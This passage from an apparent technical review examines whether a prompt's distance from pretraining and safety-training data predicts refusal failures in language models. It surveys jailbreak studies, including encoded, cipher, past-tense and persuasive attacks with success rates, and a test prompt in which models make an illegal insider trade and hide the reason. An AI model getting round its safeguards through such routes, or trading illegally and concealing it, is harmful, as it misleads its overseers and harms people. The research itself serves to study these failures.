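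The familiar test type consisted of 200 plain harmful requests. Besides the past-tense and persuasive requests, the unfamiliar types were jailbreaks that users had shared online and a role-play that pretends to use a cipher. The table gives the percentage of attacks that succeeded, as judged by Llama-Guard-3-8B. The first two columns of results use the model's single most likely response, and the last uses the best of 64 sampled responses:

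| Test prompts | Small training set | Large training set | Large training set, best of 64 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests | 7.5 | 3.5 | 1.5 |
| Shared jailbreaks | 31.5 | 45.5 | 5.0 |
| Cipher role-play | 50.0 | 58.0 | 16.5 |
| Past tense | 66.0 | 50.0 | 20.0 |
| Persuasion | 84.0 | 92.0 | 32.0 |

More training data reduced failures on the plain and past-tense requests but increased them on the other three types.

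With 128 samples, attack success fell by 60 percent on average across the unfamiliar types. Wang and colleagues conclude that the model has enough knowledge to handle these attacks but that refusal training does not reliably make the model use it. But the test is very lenient, because an attack counts as a failure if the best of the 128 responses is safe. If each response has a 3 percent chance of being safe, the chance that all 128 are unsafe is 0.97¹²⁸, or about 2 percent. A model that nearly always complies could therefore appear to resist 98 percent of attacks. The result shows that the model can produce a safe response, but an ordinary user gets only one sample.

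To explain the failures, Wang and colleagues plotted the activations along their principal components at layers 15, 17, 20 and 22. Plain harmful requests were clearly separate from helpful ones, but the unfamiliar attacks lay among the helpful requests, away from the plain harmful ones. They interpret this as a large divergence between training and test data, but they did not compute that or any other distance. Groups that overlap in these plots may be well separated in directions that the plots leave out.

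They also plotted two models whose training had acted directly on their activations. In both, the attacks were clearly separate from helpful requests. But both models started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a chat model that already had safety training. Before further training, it failed on only 2 percent of the shared jailbreaks and none of the cipher role-plays, but on 21 percent of the past-tense requests and 32 percent of the persuasive ones. The different starting model could explain much of the contrast between the plots.

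If the plots are accurate, the attacks may be close to the training data, because that data includes the helpful prompts. If the attacks had the same activations as the helpful prompts, a model that had learned its training data perfectly would answer every attack. Helpful prompts make up most of the training data, so most of this failure would appear in the λ term of the domain-adaptation bound and little in the divergence term.

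### Displacement towards the answered prompts

Jain, Lubana and colleagues had already found a similar pattern under more controlled conditions in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (2024). They trained small transformers on an artificial language in which each input combines an operation with the material it acts on. Certain combinations counted as unsafe, much as "design" is harmless with "bicycle" but not with "bomb". Safety training taught the models to output a fixed null token for unsafe inputs. Jain and colleagues compared three training methods and repeated some of their measurements on Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B.

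For each input x, they compared its distances from the average unsafe activation μ_U and the average safe activation μ_S:

τ(x) = ‖h(x) − μ_U‖ − ‖h(x) − μ_S‖

A positive τ means that the input is closer to the safe average. Safety training separated the activations of safe and unsafe inputs, especially in the deeper layers, and stronger training methods separated them more. Successful attacks had activations resembling those of safe inputs, and the kinds of attack that succeeded more often resembled them more closely.

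One of these attacks used operations that were absent from the safety data but had exactly the same effect as operations that were present. An encoder that captured meaning perfectly would assign a distance of zero between the absent operations and their equivalents. In the models' activations, however, the successful attacks of this kind were close to safe inputs.

Jain and colleagues analysed only successful attacks, so their results do not show how often an attack with safe-looking activations fails. They also tested whether the change made by safety training affects refusal, by extending the weight changes from the weakest training method further in the same direction. This moved the two groups further apart and made the model harder to attack, and the model still performed well on safe inputs.

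Both studies suggest that a prompt's direction from the refused training prompts matters as well as its distance. Suppose the mean of the refused prompts is at (0, 0) and the mean of the answered prompts is at (10, 0). Test prompts at (6, 0) and (−6, 0) are both 6 away from the refused mean. The first is only 4 away from the answered mean, so τ is 6 − 4 = 2, and the model may well answer it. The second is 16 away from the answered mean, so τ is 6 − 16 = −10. It may be just as new as the first, but its position gives no reason to expect the model to treat it as harmless.

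Mahalanobis distance could hide this difference. In the artificial-language experiments, a single direction accounted for nearly 62 percent of the variation among unsafe inputs after safety training, compared with 12 percent among safe ones. If that direction also leads from refused to answered prompts, dividing by the spread of the refused prompts along it shrinks the displacement that matters for refusal. It would be sensible to report the distances to both groups, with and without this rescaling.

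### Perplexity and likelihood differences

Perplexity uses the model's predictions instead of its activations. For a prompt x with tokens x₁ to x_T, it is

PPL(x) = exp(−(1/T) Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁))

If the model assigns probabilities of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4 to the four tokens of a prompt, their product is 1/256 and the perplexity is 256^(1/4) = 4. On average, the model's uncertainty at each step equals that of a choice among four equally likely tokens.

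Low perplexity mainly indicates closeness to the pretraining data, because there is far more of it than safety data. A harmful question in plain English can have low perplexity even if the safety data contains nothing like it. Perplexity can also be high for questions in an unusual encoding, even if the safety data contains many of them.

Safety training also tends to leave only a weak trace in the likelihood of its prompts. Supervised fine-tuning usually minimises

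−Σ log p(yⱼ | x, y₁, …, yⱼ₋₁)

where x is the prompt and y the response. The prompt appears only as a condition, so the training never directly rewards the model for predicting the prompt's words. The objectives in both Jain and colleagues' study and Wang and colleagues' reasoning method have this form, and reinforcement learning likewise rewards the response. The prompt's likelihood can still change, because the same weights predict prompts and responses, but the change is a side effect.

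A comparison of two models can remove the effect of general familiarity. The difference in log-likelihood between the base model and the safety-trained one is

Δ(x) = log p_base(x) − log p_tuned(x)

If a common phrase has a log-likelihood of −20 under both models and a strange one has −60 under both, the difference is 0 for each phrase. A negative difference means that training made the prompt more likely, possibly because the training data contained something similar.

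Zhang, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector*, tested this idea on changes of topic. They fine-tuned Llama 2 on newsgroup posts and tried to detect texts from other sources. For sentences from film reviews, the likelihood alone had an AUROC of 0.008, so it ranked nearly every pair backwards, while the likelihood ratio between the two models had an AUROC of 1.000. Length is a probable cause of the reversal, because each extra token lowers a text's total likelihood and the review sentences are much shorter than most posts. For full-length film reviews, the likelihood alone had an AUROC of 0.755.

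The ratio's near-perfect result may not carry over to safety prompts. The newsgroup model learned to predict the posts themselves, whereas safety training usually teaches only the responses. Even for ordinary question answering, Zhang and colleagues describe the ratio as ineffective on short questions. Their score includes an answer generated by the fine-tuned model. This would be circular for refusals, because safety training makes stock refusals much more likely, so a prompt that the model refuses would look close to the safety data.

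Post-training prompts can nevertheless leave a trace. Barbero, Gu and colleagues (2025) found in *Extracting alignment data in open models* that open models can reproduce material from their post-training data, including prompts from reinforcement learning. Some of that material may also have appeared in pretraining, and a model that reproduces some prompts may show no measurable trace of others. A direct test of the likelihood difference would compare known safety training prompts with unused prompts from the same source. If the two groups had similar values of Δ, the measure could not detect even exact copies, let alone rank new prompts by distance.

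### Distances in a space that training has changed

Safety training changes the activations used to compute the distance. When a model learns to refuse a new kind of request, its activations for that request may also become more like those for other refused prompts, which reduces the distance. A distance measured after training may therefore predict refusal partly because the activations already reflect whether the model will refuse. This is especially likely at the last token of the prompt, just before the model starts its response.

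A distance measured inside the safety-trained model can help to diagnose a failure, but it does not predict how far refusal training will generalise. To predict that, the evaluator can use the activations of the base model, which safety training has not altered. This need not make the distance less sensitive. *Is Fine-tuning Needed?* (2023) found that distances in a pretrained model detected changes of domain better than distances in fine-tuned versions. However, that result is about recognising unfamiliar text, and the base model's activations may still be a poor guide to refusal.

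The distance is worth measuring both before and after safety training. Suppose two test prompts are equally far from the refused prompts in the base model, but only one is close to them after training. This difference could not have been predicted from the base-model distances, but the distances after training show where the training took effect.

The circularity is worst when training targets the measurement itself. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), the researchers kept refitting probes during such training. The refitted probes rotated by up to about 90 degrees, and a fixed probe stopped working.

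### Comparing model versions

Changes to the activation space also make distances hard to compare across checkpoints (saved versions of a model). In *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) argue that even small changes can make an old measurement useless. They trained a classifier to detect toxic comments from a model's embeddings, then altered the embeddings of the test comments to imitate a model update. The classifier's AUROC fell from 0.90 to about 0.51, and it made 72 percent of its errors with high confidence.

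Sahoo and colleagues simulated this drift and acknowledge that real updates may behave differently. They also understate the size of the simulated changes. They equate noise of 0.02 with a rotation of about 1 degree, but their formula adds that much noise to each of 896 coordinates. The noise then has a total length of about 0.02 × √896 = 0.60, which turns an embedding of length 1 by about 31 degrees.

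Another simulation in the paper shifts every embedding by the same vector. This adds the same amount to every classifier score, so apart from a small effect of rescaling the embeddings, the order of the scores should stay the same and the ROC-AUC should hardly change. The paper reports that the ROC-AUC collapses here too, which casts some doubt on the simulation. The paper's claim that instruction tuning makes toxic comments harder to separate is also weak, because it compares a base model with 0.6 billion parameters to an instruction-tuned model with 4 billion.

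Tests on real updates are more reassuring. Tsatsos trained probes to detect harmful requests in four base models, then applied them unchanged to two successors of each: an instruction-tuned model and a model trained on a stronger reasoning model's outputs. The direction from the average safe prompt to the average unsafe one rotated by 17 to 35 degrees, but the probes' AUC changed by only −0.011 to +0.027 on XSTest and by −0.015 to +0.053 on other prompts.

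These rotations are similar in size to the 31 degrees in the simulation, but they can affect a classifier very differently. Random noise moves each prompt in its own direction, so it can push a harmful prompt and a harmless one past each other, whereas a rotation moves all the prompts together. Even after a 35-degree rotation, a fixed probe would keep cos 35°, or 82 percent, of the separation between harmful and harmless prompts if nothing else changed. The models trained on reasoning outputs kept 88 to 98 percent.

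The probes flagged 29 to 42 percent of the OR-Bench prompts that sound harmful but are harmless. An activation distance along the same direction would therefore partly reflect alarming words, which is one of the problems that measuring inside the model was meant to avoid.

Even if a probe still works on a later checkpoint, distances may not be comparable between checkpoints, because the probe uses one direction in the activation space and the usual distance measures use all of them. After training on reasoning outputs, the cosine similarity between a prompt's old and new activations was between 0.79 and 0.96. An evaluator should therefore recompute the activations of both the reference set and the test set for each checkpoint. Each distance should then be compared with the typical distances among training prompts in the same checkpoint, because a change from 12 in one checkpoint to 15 in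 the next means little by itself.

*Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) offers a possible remedy, which is to describe each activation by its relation to a shared set of anchor texts. When the researchers fine-tuned Qwen models on refusal data, probes based on one version of these descriptions degraded less than ordinary probes. For a refusal test, the anchors could be a fixed set of refused and answered prompts. The evaluator could then track whether each test prompt moves closer to the refused or the answered group between checkpoints.

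## Evidence from two reference corpora: new to safety training, familiar from pretraining

In pretraining, a model learns to read many languages, formats and encodings that its safety training may never cover, so a prompt can be close to the pretraining data but far from the safety training data. Measuring both distances gives four combinations, each with a different expected response:

| | Near the pretraining data | Far from the pretraining data |
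|---|---|---|
| Near the safety training data | A plain English request for help picking a neighbour's lock. The model understands it and has learned to refuse similar requests, so it should refuse. | The same request in a scrambled spelling that the developer invented for the safety data. The model should refuse, though perhaps only because it recognises the scrambling. |
| Far from the safety training data | The same request in a language that is common on the web but missing from the safety data. The model understands it and may answer. | The same request in a cipher that the model cannot read. The model will probably reply with confusion or nonsense. |

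Harmless requests help interpret two of these cells. If the model also refuses a scrambled request for a cake recipe, it has learned to refuse scrambled text. If it cannot answer a harmless question in the cipher, its failure to give a harmful answer is not evidence about its safety training.

A single "novelty" score that merges the two distances would hide these differences. Assuming that a model has to understand a request to give a harmful answer,

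P(harmful answer) = P(understands) × P(answers, given that it understands)

Distance from the pretraining data tends to lower the chance that the model understands a request, and distance from the safety data may raise the chance that it answers a request it understands. Suppose the model understands every plain request and answers 2 percent of them. It understands 95 percent of the foreign-language requests and answers 40 percent of the ones it understands. For ciphers, those figures are 5 percent and 90 percent. The rates of harmful answers are then 2, 38 and 4.5 percent. A score that merged the two distances would rank the ciphers as the most novel prompts, so the rate of harmful answers would rise with novelty and then fall. The correlation between the score and harmful answers could be positive, negative or near zero, depending on how many prompts of each kind the test set contains.

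### Mismatched generalization

The idea comes from *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023), which proposes two reasons why safety training fails. In "mismatched generalization", a prompt lies outside the safety training data but within the scope of the much larger and more varied pretraining corpus, so the model can follow the request but has not learned to refuse it. In "competing objectives", a prompt makes the model's training to follow instructions conflict with its training to refuse.

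They tried 30 kinds of prompt, including a plain control, on GPT-4, Claude v1.3 and GPT-3.5 Turbo, with 32 harmful requests that the developers' own safety testing had covered. They labelled each response by hand as a refusal, an on-topic answer or unclear. The third label is useful because it separates a model that does not understand from one that understands and complies. The table gives some of the results in percent:

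| Form of the request | Model | Answered | Refused | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | GPT-4 | 3 | 94 | 3 |
| Plain | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3 | 97 | 0 |
| Base64, a standard text encoding | GPT-4 | 34 | 66 | 0 |
| Base64 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | 3 | 6 | 91 |
| ROT13, a simple cipher | GPT-4 | 16 | 22 | 62 |
| ROT13 | Claude v1.3 | 3 | 6 | 91 |

GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly could not follow the Base64 requests, but GPT-4 could and answered a third of them. A prompt can therefore move between cells of the two-by-two table as models improve. Wei and colleagues concluded that larger models would not solve the problem, because safety training must also cover each new ability. These models are long out of date, so the rates are only of historical interest.

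The results are weaker evidence for mismatched generalization than the name suggests. The Base64 prompts that GPT-4 answered 34 percent of the time also changed the instructions for the reply. When only the request was encoded, GPT-4 answered 9 percent of the 32 requests and refused 88 percent. That is three answers, compared with one for the plain versions. Either refusal had carried over to encoded text quite well, or OpenAI's safety data already contained encoded text. Wei and colleagues could not check which, because the training data were secret. They describe the confirmation of their paper's two hypotheses as indirect.

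Claude v1.3 may illustrate how a model responds to attacks that are close to its safety data. It refused every role-play attack, and Wei and colleagues cite evidence that Anthropic had trained it to refuse harmful role-play. It also refused a harmless control request inside the same role-plays. But at least one other attack method worked for each of the 32 harmful requests.

Later work has mostly restated or refined the hypothesis. Peláez-González, Herrera-Poyatos and colleagues (2025), in *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models*, argue that preference data cannot feasibly cover everything in the pretraining data. As a third weakness, they add that some harmful topics appear in the safety data but with too few examples for reliable refusal. A nearest-neighbour distance would not detect this, since one close training prompt is enough to make a test prompt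 look covered. Counting the training prompts within a fixed distance would be more informative.

*Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025) found that attacks based on ciphers and less common languages produced less harmful answers than the models' refusal rates would suggest, probably because these formats also lower response quality. It warns that these attacks could become more dangerous as models get better at reading them. That fits the product above, with the first factor increasing over time.

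*aiXamine* (2026) compares safety training to overfitting, arguing that refusals increase in targeted scenarios but do not generalise beyond the training distribution. Its evidence is that models score unevenly across categories within a test. In the safety-alignment tests, a model's best and worst categories differed by 16.8 percentage points on average. However, some categories may be harder or more ambiguous, so an uneven score does not show that the weak categories are far from the training data.

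### Counting matches in a pretraining corpus

A prompt's nearest neighbour is easy to find among a few hundred thousand safety examples but much harder to find in trillions of tokens of pretraining text, so researchers mostly search pretraining text for exact word sequences. *Infini-gram* (Liu, Min and colleagues, 2024) introduces a search engine that counts how often a sequence of any length occurs in a corpus.

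The engine uses a suffix array, which is a list of every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. The corpus "the cat saw the dog" has five positions, which sort into "cat saw the dog", "dog", "saw the dog", "the cat saw the dog" and "the dog". Sorting puts the two occurrences of "the" next to each other, so the engine can count a phrase by finding just the first and last entries that begin with it. Doubling the corpus adds only about one step to each search.

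Building the index for a corpus of 1.4 trillion tokens took about two days on one machine with 128 processors. Counting a phrase of any length then takes less than 20 milliseconds on average. The original release indexed four public corpora (Dolma, RedPajama, the Pile and C4) with about 5 trillion tokens in total.

Short n-grams are of little use for comparing prompts with a corpus as large as those used in pretraining. For each token in a sample of human-written text, Liu, Min and colleagues found the longest run of immediately preceding tokens that also occurs in a corpus of 360 billion tokens. They had first removed documents from the corpus that overlapped heavily with the sample. The median run was six tokens, and more than 90 percent of the runs had at least four. Nearly every ordinary sentence would therefore look familiar if judged by 4-gram overlap with such a corpus. The length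 of the longest match, or the share of the prompt covered by long matches, distinguishes prompts better.

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) uses the same kind of index to trace a model's responses to its full training data. It finds the longest verbatim matches and keeps about one for every 20 tokens of the response, favouring long matches with rare words. It then retrieves the documents that contain them, which takes about 4.5 seconds for a typical response. An auditor could run the same search on test prompts.

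OLMoTrace covers all the training data of OLMo-2-32B-Instruct, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI:

| Stage | Documents | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | 3,081 million | 4,575 billion |
| Midtraining (a shorter stage on selected data) | 81 million | 34 billion |
| Post-training, including safety training | 1.7 million | 1.6 billion |

Post-training supplies about 0.03 percent of the tokens. If an auditor searched all the stages together, the longest match would nearly always come from pretraining, so the combined distance would give almost no information about safety training.

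Exact matching also misses close copies. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code with renamed variables. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of 7 tokens, but on snippets longer than 15 tokens it ranked the true source much lower than a competing method did, because the new names broke long matches into short ones. *Gaperon* (2025) used infini-gram counts to look for questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge, in pretraining corpora. Differences in formatting hid some leaked questions, and some matched questions were false positives.

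Encoded prompts are a more serious difficulty because a model learns to read them through experience with the encoding. A harmful request in Base64 may share no long sequence with the pretraining corpus even if the corpus contains millions of other Base64 strings. Exact matching would then place the standard example of mismatched generalization in the cell that is far from both corpora. An auditor could count the pretraining documents that use the encoding, but would need a separate detector to find them.

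The base model's perplexity is an alternative that can reflect familiarity with an encoding or language without access to the corpus. It does not always agree with the counts. Where Llama 2 models gave the actual next word a very low probability, Liu, Min and colleagues could still predict it more than 20 percent of the time from the longest match in their corpus. Perplexity also rises with unusual content, even when the format is familiar. The most direct way to check whether a model can read a format is to ask it harmless questions in that format and count the correct answers.

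### One prompt on both axes

The numbers in this example are invented. A test prompt asks in Portuguese how to pick the lock on a neighbour's front door. The pretraining data contain plenty of Portuguese, but the safety training data contain only English.

The auditor first embeds the test prompt and finds the nearest refused prompt in the safety data. The two have a cosine similarity of 0.55, so the distance is 0.45. To judge whether that is large, the auditor takes 1,000 refused prompts out of the safety data and measures how far each lies from its nearest neighbour among the rest. Of these distances, 950 are below 0.45, so the test prompt gets a safety-data score of 95.

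Next, the auditor calculates the prompt's perplexity under the base model, which is 18. Among 1,000 ordinary web questions of similar length, 350 have a lower perplexity, so the pretraining score is 35. The longest exact match in the pretraining corpus covers 9 of the prompt's 20 tokens, which also suggests that the prompt is fairly ordinary text.

The auditor scores three other versions of the request in the same way:

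| Version | Safety-data score | Pretraining score | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain English | 10 | 30 | 20 |
| Portuguese | 95 | 35 | 65 |
| Scrambled spelling used in the safety data | 35 | 95 | 65 |
| Unreadable cipher | 99 | 99 | 99 |

The Portuguese and scrambled versions have the same average, but the model is much more likely to answer the Portuguese one. A different encoder could also move the Portuguese prompt to another cell. A good multilingual encoder might place it next to its English translation, giving it a safety-data score of about 10.

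### Open models as a test bed

Testing whether the two distances predict refusals requires the pretraining data, the safety training data, and the model both before and after safety training. Most developers publish at most the model, but the Allen Institute's OLMo series is an exception. The first release, *OLMo* (2024), included more than 500 intermediate checkpoints and tools for checking which data the model was trained on at each step. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) describes a release with thousands of checkpoints. An auditor can therefore measure the distance to the data a given checkpoint had been trained on.

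*Olmo 3* (2025) divides base training into pretraining, midtraining and an extension to longer texts. The model then goes through supervised fine-tuning, preference tuning and reinforcement learning on a data collection called Dolci. Spiesberger and colleagues have already embedded all the post-training data, though not to study refusals. Even with open data, someone has to decide what counts as safety training data. Pretraining text can also contain refusals, which may be one reason the Olmo 3 base model already refuses many unsafe prompts.

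No published study appears to have measured both distances for the same safety prompts and compared them with the model's refusals. The closest one varies the pretraining data but doesn't measure any distances. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) started with 75 models of 1 billion parameters, pretrained on 25 corpora with three random seeds each. They post-trained each model twice on the Tülu 3 data, changing only the order of the examples, which produced 150 models. After removing jailbreak prompts that overlapped with the post-training data, they sampled 20 responses from every model to each of the remaining 3,212.

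For each pair of models, they correlated the share of responses to each prompt that were not refusals, with a correction for sampling noise:

| What the two models share | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 |
| The same pretraining data, but different runs | 0.811 |
| Neither the run nor the pretraining data | 0.779 |

There is a limit to what any distance from the training data can predict, because two runs on the same data have the same distances for every prompt yet fail on noticeably different prompts. Suppose each model's failure rate on a prompt is the sum of a part common to all runs on that data and an independent part specific to the run. The correlation of 0.811 between runs is then the common part's share of the variance. A distance can explain only the common part, so it can account for at most about 81 percent of the variance in one model's failure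 rates, which corresponds to a correlation of √0.811, or 0.90.

By the same reasoning, a predictor that ignores which corpus a model was trained on could still reach about 78 percent, so knowing the corpus adds only about 3 percentage points. This comparison covers only differences between the 25 corpora, so the small gain doesn't rule out a larger effect of distance from the pretraining data. If all the corpora contain plenty of role-play and very little of some cipher, the effect of that familiarity is common to all the models and the comparison can't detect it. A stronger test would remove a language or encoding from one corpus and leave the rest unchanged.

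The pretraining data mattered more for how often a model failed. The choice of corpus accounted for 49 percent of the variance in average failure rates (uncertainty interval 12 to 70 percent), the pretraining run for 32 percent, and the order of the post-training examples for 19 percent. The scorer, WildGuard, missed many refusals and put the average failure rate at 53 percent. Chang and colleagues corrected this to 28 percent after checking a sample by hand. Using their own labels on four models, they confirmed that models from the same run agree more closely.

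If you test a distance on a single model, some of the unexplained failures will be specific to that pretraining run. In 23 percent of comparisons between two corpora, using one model per corpus misidentified which corpus led to more failures, judged by the average of all six models for each corpus. It would be sensible to test a distance on several runs before concluding whether it works.

### Safety text at the end of pretraining

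Lu and colleagues varied the pretraining data while keeping the safety training the same. They took a version of OLMo-2-1B already trained on 49 billion tokens and continued its pretraining in separate branches, each on 500 million tokens of a single kind of text. One branch got ordinary web text, and another got safety text made up of harmful scenarios, unsafe draft responses and critiques of them. All branches then went through the same supervised fine-tuning, which included refusals, followed by direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model to favour the better of two responses. The DPO data targeted helpfulness, not safety.

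After supervised fine-tuning, the web branch refused 89.5 percent of harmful prompts and the safety branch 88.2 percent, averaged over three test sets. DPO then cut the refusal rate by 32.2 percentage points in the web branch and 24.0 in the safety branch. The benefit of the safety text therefore appeared only after DPO.

The safety corpus has only 219 million tokens, so the model saw it about 2.3 times. To check whether repetition caused the effect, Lu and colleagues trained another branch on a single pass. They also trained two branches on both safety text and filtered web text, in opposite orders. The table gives the percentage points of refusal lost during DPO:

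| Last text in pretraining | AdvBench | BeaverTails | XSTest, unsafe prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web text | 11.8 | 35.3 | 51.2 |
| Safety text, repeated | 7.2 | 28.0 | 35.7 |
| Safety text, one pass | 7.9 | 30.1 | 35.3 |
| Filtered web text, then safety text | 2.6 | 25.2 | 34.8 |
| Safety text, then filtered web text | 12.7 | 44.2 | 50.7 |

One pass gave most of the benefit, so repetition is not the main cause. The order of the text made a large difference. The last two branches were trained on the same text, but their average losses were 21 and 36 points. Each test prompt is the same distance from both branches' training data as a whole, so a distance from pretraining data that doesn't account for when the model was trained on the text cannot explain this gap.

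The experiment also shows that closeness to pretraining data does not always weaken refusal. In mismatched generalization, familiarity gives the model the ability to answer. Here, the familiar text included critiques of harmful answers, and the models kept more of their refusals. Refusal phrases do not seem to be the cause, because a branch trained on writing about norms and AI governance, which contained more explicit refusals, got no consistent protection. An auditor who finds a close match in the pretraining corpus should therefore read the surrounding text.

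Lu and colleagues did not measure distances, so it is unclear whether the protection was greatest for prompts close to the safety text. The results by test set give some reason to doubt it. BeaverTails was one of the sources of the safety text, so its prompts are probably the closest, even though the main experiment excluded those that overlapped with it. In that experiment, the safety text prevented 16 percent of the loss on BeaverTails, compared with 28 percent on AdvBench and 31 percent on XSTest. But the three test sets differ in many other ways.

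The effect also appeared with another model family, and with reinforcement learning on arithmetic instead of DPO. It was much weaker when the safety text came later in a long pretraining run. The same 500 million tokens prevented 9.1 points of loss after 49 billion tokens of pretraining, 3.0 points after 504 billion and about 0.5 points after 4 trillion. Commercial models train on trillions of tokens, so a safety corpus of this size would probably do little for them.

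Some of the retained refusal was also indiscriminate, as the safety branch refused more harmless prompts that sound harmful. The two branches' responses differed at most weakly on a harm classifier's scores. *A Granular Study of Safety Pretraining under Model Abliteration* (2025) reports a related result. Models whose pretraining combined several safety measures, including filtered text and examples of refusals, kept more of their refusals of harmful requests after researchers edited them to suppress refusal.

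### A widely published safety prompt

In January 2026, the Aithos Foundation argued in *Why Safety Prompts Should Stay Out of Training Data* that exposure to a published test prompt can make a model less safe. The foundation used a prompt, published by researchers in November 2023, that gives the model a chance to commit insider trading. It wrote 200 rewordings in four groups of 50: much shorter, slightly shorter, slightly longer and much longer than the original. It ran every prompt 100 times on each model and counted how often the model made the illegal trade.

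Qwen 3 did so in about 31 percent of runs on the original, but rarely on the much longer versions and almost never on the much shorter ones. Llama 3.3's rate was above 85 percent on the original and close to zero on the much shorter versions. For its much longer versions, the report is contradictory, with near-perfect refusal in one passage and high violation rates in another. Both models' training data extend past the prompt's publication, and the foundation suggests that prior exposure may have created a "blind spot" around it.

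The results do not establish that Qwen 3 or Llama 3.3 was trained on the prompt. If exposure caused the peak, models trained before November 2023 should not have one. But Claude 3 Haiku, which the foundation says should not have had access to the prompt, also did worst on the original and on versions of similar length. The foundation attributes the older models' results to the prompt's length, structure and framing, which happen to elicit violations. That could also explain the results for Qwen 3 and Llama 3.3. Researchers tend to publish prompts that work, so a published prompt is likely to be more effective than a typical rewording even if later models have not seen it.

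A model that had memorised the exact wording should treat the original prompt differently from rewordings of the same length. Qwen 3 violated at similar rates on both, which suggests that length or structure was the cause. Llama 3.3 had its highest rate on the original, but this compares one prompt with groups of 50 whose rates varied widely, so some individual rewordings may have had rates as high. Claude Sonnet 4, released well after the prompt was published, did not make the trade on any version, so if it had seen the prompt, exposure alone was not enough to cause violations.

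Exposure could still have contributed, and its effect would depend on the stage of training. Safety data that paired the prompt with a refusal should reduce violations. Pretraining data that contained the original research would describe GPT-4 making the trade and then hiding the reason, and a model might learn to continue such descriptions. The report does not distinguish between these possibilities.

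If the corpus is secret, one can test for exposure by giving the base model the first half of the prompt and seeing whether it writes the rest. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) found that some base models, when asked to continue a few test questions, also wrote out other questions from the same test, with answers. Running the same check on unpublished rewordings of the insider trading prompt would show how much of the text a model can guess without having seen it. Reciting the original prompt would be strong evidence of exposure, though failure to recite it would prove little.

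Even proof that a model saw a prompt in pretraining would not show that the exposure changed its behaviour. When *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* marked every leaked question as wrong, the scores of two strong base models fell by only 1.5 and 1.3 points. To measure the effect on safety, researchers could continue pretraining two copies of an open model, one with the published prompt and one without, give both the same safety training, and compare their violation rates on the original prompt and on rewordings of the same length.

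## Controlled fine-tuning experiments: does refusal fade with distance?

In a fine-tuning experiment, researchers choose the training prompts, so they can measure how far each test prompt is from those prompts and check where the model refuses. But they measure distance only from the data they add, and many of these experiments start from a chat model that its developer has already trained to refuse, using prompts the researchers have not seen.

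### Training on 47 jailbreaks

In *The Evaluation Game*, Wang and colleagues used a fine-tuning experiment to test the assumption behind their coverage theory, that training on a prompt protects only the prompts near it. They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. All the harmful prompts came from the adversarial part of WildJailbreak, which consists of harmful requests written as jailbreaks.

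To choose the training prompts, they embedded this collection with each model, divided it into eight clusters, and from each cluster took the prompt with the closest neighbours. They did this for three models with two kinds of embedding each, which gave 3 × 2 × 8 = 48 prompts, or 47 after removing a duplicate. They then used low-rank adaptation (LoRA) to train each model to refuse these prompts. LoRA keeps the original weights fixed and trains a small correction to them. In the main runs the correction had rank 1, the smallest possible. Each run used 1,600 training examples, so each prompt was used about 34 times.

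The test panel contained 2,999 other prompts from the same collection:

| How the researchers chose the panel prompts | Number |
|---|---|
| Nearest neighbours of the training prompts | 2,116 |
| Further prompts at a short distance | 499 |
| Random sample of the rest | 384 |

They measured the straight-line distance from each panel prompt to the nearest training prompt, using the model's activations from before this fine-tuning. The distance therefore cannot reflect the fine-tuning's effects.

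They report three ways of turning a prompt's activations into one vector. The "last token" version takes the final layer's vector for the last token, and the "mean" version averages the final layer's vectors over all tokens. The "spectral" version averages each token's vectors over all layers, then takes the leading singular vector, which is the single direction that best summarises the tokens. They rescaled each distance so that the nearest panel prompt is at 0 and the farthest at 1.

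After training, Wang and colleagues sampled ten responses to each panel prompt. Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct classified each response as refusing, complying or ambiguous. They dropped the ambiguous responses, and they dropped a prompt if all ten of its responses were ambiguous either before or after fine-tuning. That left 2,717 to 2,892 prompts per model in the main runs.

### Refusal near the training prompts and far from them

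Refusal rose sharply in all three models. To describe how it varied with distance, Wang and colleagues fitted a curve that is flat near the training prompts, then rises or falls in a straight line, then is flat again. The table gives the mean refusal rates in the rank-1 runs and the heights of the two flat parts (near / far):

| Model | Mean before | Mean after | Last token | Mean of tokens | Spectral |
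|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.30 | 0.81 | 0.89 / 0.49 | 0.93 / 0.52 | 1.00 / 0.22 |
| Mistral | 0.12 | 0.86 | 0.90 / 0.68 | 0.86 / 0.58 | 0.96 / 0.57 |
| Qwen | 0.29 | 0.74 | 0.80 / 0.46 | 0.74 / 0.44 | 0.87 / 0.26 |

Refusal is lower far from the training prompts in all nine cases, but the size of the drop depends heavily on the embedding. For Llama, the drop is 40 points with the last-token embedding and 78 points with the spectral embedding. Llama's refusal also fades gradually, from a spectral distance of 0.04 to 0.47, so the region where it refuses does not look much like a ball with a sharp edge. Qwen's refusal falls between 0.20 and 0.37.

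Wang and colleagues also repeated the experiment at rank 2, for a total of 18 combinations of model, rank and embedding. For each, they compared a constant refusal rate with four curves that vary with distance, using WAIC, a score that estimates how well a fitted curve will predict new data. A WAIC difference of 2 makes one curve about 2.7 times as credible as the other. The best curve beat the constant in all 18 combinations, by between 6.7 (Mistral at rank 1, mean of tokens) and 9,046 (Qwen at rank 2, spectral). At a difference of 6.7, the constant still had a probability of about 3 percent.

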